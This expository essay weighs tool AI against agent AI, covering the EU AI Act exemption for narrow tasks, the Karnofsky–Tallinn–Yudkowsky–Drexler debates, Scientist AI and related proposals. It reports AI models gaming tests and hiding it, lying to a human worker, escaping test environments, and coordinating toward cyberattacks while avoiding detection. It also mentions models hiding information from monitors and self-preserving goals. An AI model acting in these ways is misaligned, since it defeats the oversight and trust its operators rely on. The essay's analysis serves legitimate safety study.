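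Checks between the steps help a great deal. If a checker catches 90 percent of errors and the software repeats each rejected step until it passes, about 0.1 percent of the accepted outputs are wrong, and the twenty-step job is right about 98 percent of the time. This assumes that a retry is as likely to be right as the first attempt, which won't be true for inputs the model always gets wrong.

The same calculation applies to replacing a general assistant with a series of narrow models. If the assistant does the whole job correctly 90 percent of the time, each of twenty narrow models would have to be right about 99.5 percent of the time to match it. Splitting the job is worthwhile if the narrow models are that accurate, or if their outputs are easy enough to check that people catch most of the errors along the way.

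### Do tools stay tools when people combine them?

A combination can lose properties besides reliability. John Wentworth argued in an August 2022 post, indexed on LessWrong's *Tool AI* page, that a combination of tools may not itself be a tool.

Wentworth argues that a system made entirely of tools can be an agent, starting with the example of transistors, the tiny switches in a computer chip. A transistor is a tool because it doesn't try to change the world, deceive anyone or preserve itself. But if AI agents are possible, engineers can build one out of transistors.

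A similar argument applies to understanding. Wentworth knows how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, and how to program and train a neural network on that processor. But knowing the parts and how they connect doesn't explain what happens inside the trained network. Monitoring the parts doesn't make the whole system safe either, because every switch in a computer can work properly while the computer runs a malicious program.

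This proves that combining tools doesn't always produce a tool. It doesn't show that most combinations are agents, and a translator connected to a spell checker clearly isn't one. But an agent doesn't need billions of parts. A language model that returns text is a tool, and so is a program that runs commands. A short loop can send the model's text to the program and the results back to the model, until the model outputs a message that the task is finished. The combination chooses and carries out its own steps, although each part only turns an input into an output.

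Defenders of building AI from small parts reply that they would choose the parts and connections so that people could understand the whole, as engineers already do with very complicated machines. They never expected safety to follow automatically. They see the difficulty as one of careful engineering, and they worry more that an equally powerful system that nobody understands may be much easier to build. Skeptics doubt that people understand today's complicated systems well enough to guarantee anything about them.

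Separate parts at least allow inspection between them. If one model summarizes a patient's record and another translates the summary, a person or program can read, change, or block the English text that passes between them. A single model that turns the record directly into a Vietnamese leaflet may produce no such intermediate text. The comparison with transistors is weakest here, because a person can read and judge a sentence but can learn almost nothing from the voltage at one transistor.

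How much this helps depends on whether the text contains everything that matters. Wentworth considers ordinary language an unreliable way to pass information between parts, since customers often fail to explain to sellers what they want. Models might also hide information in normal-looking text, much as the CycleGAN networks hid it in their maps, although this is less likely if developers train the parts separately.

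Inspection also gets harder as the number of models grows. A hospital can inspect the link between two models, but with thousands it would need other models to do the inspecting, and it might not know which combinations of messages to look for. Drexler proposes building general abilities from many separate services, and lists how to avoid agent-like behavior in such systems as a subject for further study.

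### The EU exemption for narrow tasks

The European Union's AI Act regulates systems largely by what they are used for. It lists eight areas in which certain uses count as high-risk, including employment, law enforcement, asylum and the courts. Companies may still sell high-risk systems, but these must meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

Article 6(3), which appears on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, exempts a system in one of these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The provider must intend the system to do at least one of the following:

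- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a completed human activity
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. A model that only gives each visa applicant a risk score is extremely narrow in the technical sense, but it counts as high-risk because it profiles the applicants.

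The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would apply the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to a system that converts scanned visa documents into text, files them under fixed headings or marks exact duplicates. The exemption would not cover labelling documents "useful" or "less useful", because that involves a judgment that could affect the decision.

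In the Commission's examples, a system that transcribes asylum interviews, translates the transcripts or writes neutral summaries is exempt because it only prepares for the assessment. It loses the exemption if it judges the applicant's credibility or links the statements to the law. A system that only transcribes court hearings is not high-risk in the first place, but it could become high-risk if AI then picks out the key arguments for a judge.

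These examples are weak because a translation can determine the outcome of a case without containing any judgment. An asylum officer who can't read the original may see a contradiction where the translator confused two dates. The European Commission acknowledges that errors in court transcripts may affect people's fundamental rights, but the classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so a speech recognizer that sometimes invents sentences, as Whisper did, would get the same classification as one that makes no errors.

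The draft deals better with combinations, treating linked systems, including AI agents, as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. In one example, an AI system calculates how often travelers on different routes overstay their visas, and an ordinary program uses those rates to flag named travelers for extra checks. The combination is high-risk, although neither part is on its own. An interview translator would also lose its exemption if it were part of an assistant that steers asylum decisions. Requiring a person to be involved is not enough to restore the exemption.

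The vendor's description also matters. If a company presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising encourages them. But a vendor could sell the same general model as a document sorter with a clearly limited purpose and qualify for the exemption, even if the model keeps its other abilities.

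Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and show it to the authorities on request. Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, wrote in July that using the exemption also requires an entry in a public database.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The legal deadline for them was 2 February 2026, but the European Commission did not publish the draft until 19 May.

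The rules are also late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard for high-risk systems by October 2026. The rules for the eight listed areas will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

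## The case for tool AI and the replies to it

The EU exemption is based on the idea that a system is less dangerous if it only prepares material for a person's decision than if it makes the decision. Some researchers want to apply the same idea to AI far more capable than today's by building it as tool AI, which gives people information or designs and doesn't itself pursue goals in the world. An agent chooses and carries out steps toward a goal with little human approval in between. Researchers disagree about whether very capable AI can remain a tool, and whether people would keep using tools if agents were more useful.

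### AI that works like Google Maps

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the programmer Jaan Tallinn had an early debate about tool AI in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (2011). Karnofsky wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps. The user enters a destination, the software scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

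Karnofsky developed the idea in a 2012 essay, which the independent researcher Gwern quotes at length in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Software can calculate the best action without carrying it out, and programmers can keep those two steps apart.
2. A program that only calculates and reports has no aim that it could serve by tricking its user.
3. People can examine the report and reject the plan.
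4. Therefore, an extremely capable AI would be much safer as a tool than as an agent, and still extraordinarily useful.

Tallinn replied that the separation in the first premise is easy to undo. Someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and carries it out. His example was a program that queries the tool for which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The tool would still only answer questions, but the combination would be a powerful agent.

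Karnofsky agreed that such a tool would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about a person using it to gain power. He also thought few people would want to connect it to anything, writing that hooking up a car to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But connecting a language model to software that carries out its instructions has turned out to be easy, and companies do it because customers want the result.

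Karnofsky also expected, wrongly, that people would write the algorithm for advanced AI themselves, as he believed they had mostly done for chess, and would therefore understand what it was calculating. KataGo and today's language models instead learned their skills in training. Developers can still stop such a model from acting, but they can't inspect its parameters and confirm that it has no aim of its own. The second premise therefore needs evidence for these models that it would not have needed for the program Karnofsky imagined.

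### Plans that people can't vet

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then working on AI risk at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a planner that only gives advice might be the best design, but denied that it would be simple to build or obviously safe. In his view, Karnofsky's sketch left four hard problems unsolved: working out what the user wants, predicting the consequences of actions, finding a good plan without trying every possible one, and explaining that plan to the user.

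How a planner searches matters because no planner can examine every option. Even Google Maps has to use shortcuts. Anyone can check whether a sequence of moves solves a Rubik's Cube, but researchers took about 30 years to find a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A planner for real-world problems would need shortcuts too, so its plans would depend partly on which solutions its search happened to reach easily.

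Explaining the plan could be just as hard. The full reason for a chess computer's recommended move may be a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence for producing a cure for cancer, nobody can confirm that it will work by reading the sequence.

Developers might respond by rewarding plans that people understand and predictions that come true. Yudkowsky repeats a reader's example of how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will certainly die soon. In despair, the patient dies by suicide. The answer counts as a success because the disease is gone at no cost and the prediction came true.

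Drexler proposes avoiding such incentives by changing what developers reward. Suppose an operation cures 80 percent of the patients who have it, and nobody recovers without it. An honest description persuades 50 percent of patients to have it, while one that omits an unpleasant side effect persuades 90 percent.

| Description | Share of all patients cured | Share cured among those who have the operation |
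|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 80% |
| Misleading | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | 80% |

A system trained to maximize the number of cures learns to mislead. If developers instead score each option by what happens when a patient takes it, a misleading description doesn't raise the score. This removes a reason to deceive but doesn't reward honesty. Drexler also expects that competition might still favor systems whose advice is harmfully appealing, because vendors want customers to like the advice.

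Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against broad plans, such as advice on whether two companies should merge. It is weaker where people can test an answer without understanding it. A laboratory could make the protein and see whether it works, although the safety of that test would then matter a great deal. A bilingual reader can check a translation without knowing how the system produced it.

Yudkowsky also admitted that he had made little progress in stating precisely what a person's approval adds. Cases of unread summaries and unchecked transcripts suggest that it often adds little. Gwern points out that people check a tool less as they use and trust it more.

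### Translation as a bounded service

Drexler starts with translation, a task that doesn't require a plan for changing the world. The table lists each step of his argument with a reply.

| Step | Reply |
|---|---|
| A translator takes in one text, returns another and is finished. | This is true of a dedicated translator, but not of an assistant that translates as part of a longer job. |
| Training for quality and efficiency focuses the system's computation on translating. | Training can leave unrelated abilities in place, as fine-tuning usually does. |
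| Seeking resources or resisting shutdown only helps with goals that extend beyond the task. | Training might produce such a goal by accident. |
| Therefore, even a translator with vast knowledge of the world need not behave strategically. | This shows that such a translator is possible, without showing that every translator will be like that. |

The argument allows a translation system to have broad knowledge. Drexler expects knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering to improve translations. He cites a Google network that translated 12 language pairs nearly as well as separate networks did. In Google's multilingual systems, sentences with the same meaning also produced similar internal activity, whatever their language. Such systems had begun to represent meaning in a general way, though translation was still their only task.

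No one has to define translation formally, because the training examples and scores define it in practice. Drexler left open how many other tasks are like this. He warned that the same broad understanding would be extremely risky in an autonomous company that pursued profit without constraints.

By 2023, general language models were doing much of the work that Drexler had expected specialized systems to do. He still thought that training and prompting them for specific tasks kept them focused on those tasks, and called this focus "flawed, but bounded".

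The evidence on prompt injection clearly supports the first half of that description. Google Translate and language models fine-tuned for translation sometimes answered questions instead of translating them.

These models were not confined to translation, since an input could switch them to another task. The damage was limited because the products could only return text. The same model with an email account would have no such limit. Drexler's phrase about bounded focus therefore fits the products better than the models inside them. Jatmo's models, which had no instruction tuning, came closer to being bounded themselves.

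### Could narrow training produce goals?

Drexler's third step, that bounded tasks give no reason to seek resources, draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis to show that a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Drexler points out that it could equally have a small goal that ends within a minute. Money, computing power and self-preservation are useless for such a goal.

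One objection to the case for tool AI is that developers choose the task and the score, but training determines what the model learns in order to score well. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) described how a model might learn to search for good outputs using its own objective, which could differ from the one its developers trained it on. They called such a model a mesa-optimizer.

Two translation models could score equally well in training even if one had learned to find the best Vietnamese version of a text and the other had learned to produce good translations only as a way to keep people using it. No test of ordinary translations would distinguish them, but the second might behave differently if it could influence whether a hospital renews its contract. Tallinn raised a similar concern in 2011, when he suggested that a question-answering system might have an implicit goal of making its answers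 true. Such a system could pursue that goal by changing the world to match its answers.

Drexler's point about efficiency gives some reason to expect the first translator. The second has to store a long-term aim and work out how translating serves it, and none of that improves the translations. But the pressure for efficiency may be weak, because an ordinary transformer of a given size does about the same amount of computation for each token whatever its parameters are. A little extra reasoning is a disadvantage only if it displaces something more useful.

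Search alone doesn't make a system seek resources. KataGo searches many moves ahead, but it plans only moves on a Go board and contains no information about computers, money or people. A translator built from a general language model does contain such information, so it lacks that protection.

Such a translator has also learned much more than translation. In pretraining, it learned to predict text by people with all kinds of goals. Gwern thought the danger of planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. The insecure-code experiments are consistent with this, since narrow fine-tuning seems to have brought out a malicious character that the models had already learned to imitate. Drexler's argument therefore applies much better to the 2017 translator, which learned only from sentence pairs, than to TranslateGemma.

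There is little evidence either way on whether translation models try to gain resources or influence. Their recorded failures are mistranslations, omissions, invented text, copied words and answering questions instead of translating them, none of which looks like such an attempt. But a translation model without tools has almost no means of making one, and a slight slant in its wording would look like an ordinary error. The nearest experimental case is CycleGAN, whose networks hid information in maps to pass their round-trip check. Nobody intended this strategy, but it only improved the networks' training score for the image at hand.

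Researchers could test more directly for a longer-term goal by giving a translation model many reports recommending that a hospital replace it with a rival product, then giving it the same reports with the two names swapped. If bilingual reviewers found that the model consistently weakened the case for replacing itself, that would be a warning sign but not proof, since the model might have read more praise of one product than of the other.

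### The pressure to build agents

A safe tool gives little protection if people replace it with an agent. Stuart Armstrong suggested in *Tools want to become agents* that a good enough tool would itself recommend the replacement. Gwern expects agents to outperform tools. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that developers are already producing agents, partly without meaning to.

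| Premises | Conclusion | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan makes good use of its owner's resources, and the AI is one of the most useful of them. | For almost any goal, the best plan is to let the AI pursue it directly. | This applies to general planners. No Vietnamese translation of a leaflet amounts to such a plan. |
| People slow a system down, and eventually they make more mistakes than they catch. | Agents get more done than tools. | Speed matters less for rare and important decisions, and laws can require human review. |
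| A system learns faster if it chooses its own data, experiments and use of computing power. | Agents also become more intelligent than tools. | Many of these choices affect nothing outside the computer. |
| Developers train models instead of writing their rules, and training on hard tasks rewards initiative. | Capable models come to act like agents even if developers want tools. | The examples come from general models, not from models trained for one bounded task. |

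In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter objected that a tool told to do one thing and then stop wouldn't create an agent, because that would disobey the order to stop. Armstrong replied that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest one that turns the tool into an agent. Its owner might not notice if the plan were complicated and had this effect only indirectly. A reader argued in a later comment that there was no problem to solve, since Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu when someone asks for the way to Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong also acknowledged that it was unclear how far such toy examples apply to real systems. In practice, people have thought of building agents without a machine suggesting it.

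Gwern's case for agents starts from Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If everything except the human step becomes instantaneous, then

maximum speedup = 1 / share of the original time that the person takes

If a human supervisor accounts for half of a trading program's delay, speeding up the software can at most double the overall speed. Suppose a hospital leaflet used to take 30 minutes to translate and 10 to review. With instant machine translation, only the 10 minutes of review remain, so any further time saving has to come from reviewing less. People are most tempted to drop the review when the translator is fast and good, because review then takes up most of the time and finds so few errors that it seems pointless.

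For some years, people and computers playing chess together did better when the person chose among the computer's suggestions. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

Drexler accepts that people in markets and on battlefields have an incentive to hand fast, tactical decisions to AI. He thinks the incentive is weak for strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. The last reason is the least convincing, because strategic advice is among the hardest outputs to check.

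Gwern offers a short proof that agents are at least as intelligent as tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. This proof compares ideal systems, but Gwern notes that a real agent needs enough data to learn when not to act.

Gwern also defines action very broadly, to include a transformer's choice of which words to weigh most heavily. By that standard, every modern translation model is already partly an agent, and this is harmless. Gwern's argument is stronger for scientific research, where a system that can choose its next experiment will often learn more from each one.

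Gwern thinks Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool AI, is less passive than it looks. When enough drivers follow its directions, they change the traffic it is supposed to predict. A tool that only gives information can still have large effects if many people follow its recommendations.

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on cases in which models went beyond their instructions. OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. GPT-4 recruited a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block software, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid this in other files. These cases show that training for results can produce initiative and deception that nobody asked for. In the programming case, the cause was close to the familiar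 problem of optimizing against an imperfect checker.

### A tool economy and an agent economy

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a study for the research organization RAND, estimated how much money is at stake. It compares an economy that uses AI only to assist people with one in which AI agents can replace them. In the tool economy, output is

Y = K^α × (A × L)^(1−α)

and in the agent economy it is

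Y = K^α × (A × (L + ω × N))^(1−α)

K is the stock of buildings and machines, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The constant α, set at 0.35, determines how much output depends on K.

Research raises A in both economies. AI tools make each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive, while AI agents do research themselves, each at least as productively as a person. The number of agents depends on how much computing power the economy buys, so N can grow much faster than the human population as computing power gets cheaper.

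Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain assumptions.

| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| No further gains from AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| AI tools only | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| AI agents | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, the agent economy was 3.55 times as large as the tool economy by 2045. That average owes a lot to a few simulations in which output exploded. At the median growth rates, the ratio after 20 years would be

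(1.046 / 1.020)²⁰ ≈ 1.65

so in a typical simulation the agent economy ends up about two thirds larger. This is still a huge difference. In about 2 percent of the simulations, the tool economy grew faster, because agents were few and inefficient.

Several assumptions favor the agents: the agents are safe and do what people want, the transition causes no disruption or political backlash, and the model has no explicit limit on electricity. Sytsma presents the results as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast.

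The model may also undervalue tools. In its tool economy, AI only helps researchers, so a translation program that lets one clerk do the work of five adds nothing directly. The gap between the two economies partly reflects this choice, and partly the assumption that the number of humans limits the tool economy but not the agent economy. Because of that assumption, Sytsma calls faster growth with agents unsurprising.

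Sytsma calculates that giving up agents until 2045 would be justified if it brought other benefits, such as safety, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times one year's economic output, depending on how much people dislike risk. A catastrophe that permanently destroyed much of the economy would cost far more, so the decision depends largely on how likely agents are to cause one, a probability that Sytsma's model leaves out. A company that refuses to build agents also bears the lost profit alone, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk.

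### Tools and agents by late 2026

Specialized systems have done well at some well-defined tasks, such as translation, but the strongest general models compete with them at these tasks. Many specialized products are also built on general models. Drexler expected separate systems for separate services, but by 2023 he acknowledged that a single general model could provide many of them.

Agents have improved quickly, above all in programming and AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. That figure was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*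 (OpenAI, November 2026) estimated that OpenAI's agents finished, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, twice the share in March.

Misbehavior by AI agents has also spread. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes months of serious incidents. Agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection, and some coordinated toward goals nobody had given them, such as launching cyberattacks.

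These developments support Gwern's prediction about demand and what Yudkowsky and Soares say about unintended initiative. They don't refute Drexler's claim that a bounded service can be capable and safe, since the incidents involved agents. But they make it harder to believe that having good tools available will keep people from building agents.

Scott Alexander anticipated part of this in his 2019 Slate Star Codex review of Drexler's report. He found the idea of superhuman services persuasive, but asked whether agents might be easier to train for work that needs broad common sense and has few past examples, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack. He also wondered whether intelligence can be kept separate from agency indefinitely, since people constantly choose what to look at, what to read and whom to ask.

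### Measurable goals and vague ones

Alexander's review also includes a worry, which he credits to Paul Christiano, that applies even if every tool remains a tool. AI services may naturally become better at measurable goals, such as clicks or profits, than at vague ones, such as giving a website's users something of real value. They would then strengthen some of society's worst tendencies without doing as much for ordinary people who want to live well.

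AI programs that are each narrow, accurate and obedient might still lead people to buy a great deal that they don't want, because selling provides a clearer training signal than customer satisfaction does. A sales program gets a score every time somebody buys, but a program meant to help customers buy only what they will be glad to own has no comparable score, because regret may come months later and nobody records it.

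Restricting AI to checkable tasks could make this imbalance worse. The rule would allow a program that maximizes a shop's sales, since anyone can count them, but might exclude one that advises customers on what they need, because it is hard to tell whether that advice is right. Something similar could happen with translation. A vendor can measure the cost per page and an automatic quality score, but a hospital that orders a translated dosage leaflet cares whether parents understood it and gave the right dose. According to Alexander, Christiano's answer is to make AI as good at vague, socially useful goals as it will be at measurable ones.

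### Scientist AI

The most developed current version of tool AI is Scientist AI, a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists. In September 2026, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to $300 million (Fortin, 2026, *Canada et Allemagne misent jusqu’à 300 M$ sur l’IA de Yoshua Bengio*).

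In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero blames much of the trouble with current assistants on how developers train them. It argues that training a model to please people teaches it to choose outputs for their effects, which can lead to flattery and, more generally, to goals nobody intended. The core of Scientist AI is instead a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. LawZero never trains it to act in the world.

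*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives the formal argument. In outline, its premises and conclusion are:

1. Training makes the Predictor approximate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a statement given all the evidence. It doesn't reward predictions for their effects on the world.
2. The training data distinguish facts from what people wrote about them. The Predictor can therefore treat a goal that somebody expresses as evidence about that person, without adopting the goal.
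3. The constraints that make the Predictor accurate also make coordinated deception costly.
4. Therefore, the Predictor can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself.

The second premise marks the main difference from an ordinary language model. Suppose a company writes that its drug is safe. A base model learns to produce similar text. The Predictor should ask how likely the drug is to be safe, given that the company wrote this. If half of such drugs are safe, and companies call 95 percent of the safe ones and 80 percent of the unsafe ones safe, then the probability is

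(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 54 percent

The company's statement hardly changes the estimate, because the company would probably have written it either way.

This design also addresses Tallinn's worry about a system that makes its own answers come true. If developers rewarded the Predictor whenever its forecasts turned out right after release, it might learn to forecast a bank's collapse because the forecast would cause a run on the bank. The Predictor is instead trained to fit evidence that already exists, so it isn't rewarded for causing what it forecasts.

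LawZero is careful not to overstate the argument, which addresses one danger, that the Predictor develops hidden goals, and depends on assumptions that a real system may not meet exactly. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or unintentional mistakes. Someone could also make the Predictor part of an agent, so Tallinn's objection about the master program still applies 15 years later.

LawZero itself plans to use Scientist AI alongside agents. The system would examine an agent's proposed actions, estimate whether they could cause harm, and block the dangerous ones. Like any checker, it would miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones, and developers could weaken it by training agents to get past it. LawZero also expects it to help researchers by proposing hypotheses in fields from medicine to AI safety.

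### Keeping three properties apart

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes that all developers avoid building systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. This limit would allow a Go program, which is superhuman but plays only Go, and an assistant that just answers questions, which is general and intelligent but has little autonomy. It would rule out a highly capable assistant that works for days on its own, with its own accounts and money.

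A ban on combining autonomy, generality and intelligence would leave room for most of the benefits that Karnofsky and Drexler hoped for. It also wouldn't require every useful model to be narrow, which is an advantage because it is hard to remove abilities from a general model. But autonomy is harder to control than the other two properties. Generality and intelligence come from expensive training, while anyone with access to a general model can add autonomy with a short program. The ban would therefore have to cover what customers do with a model as well as what its developer sells. Developers have no way to enforce it for models whose parameters are free to download.
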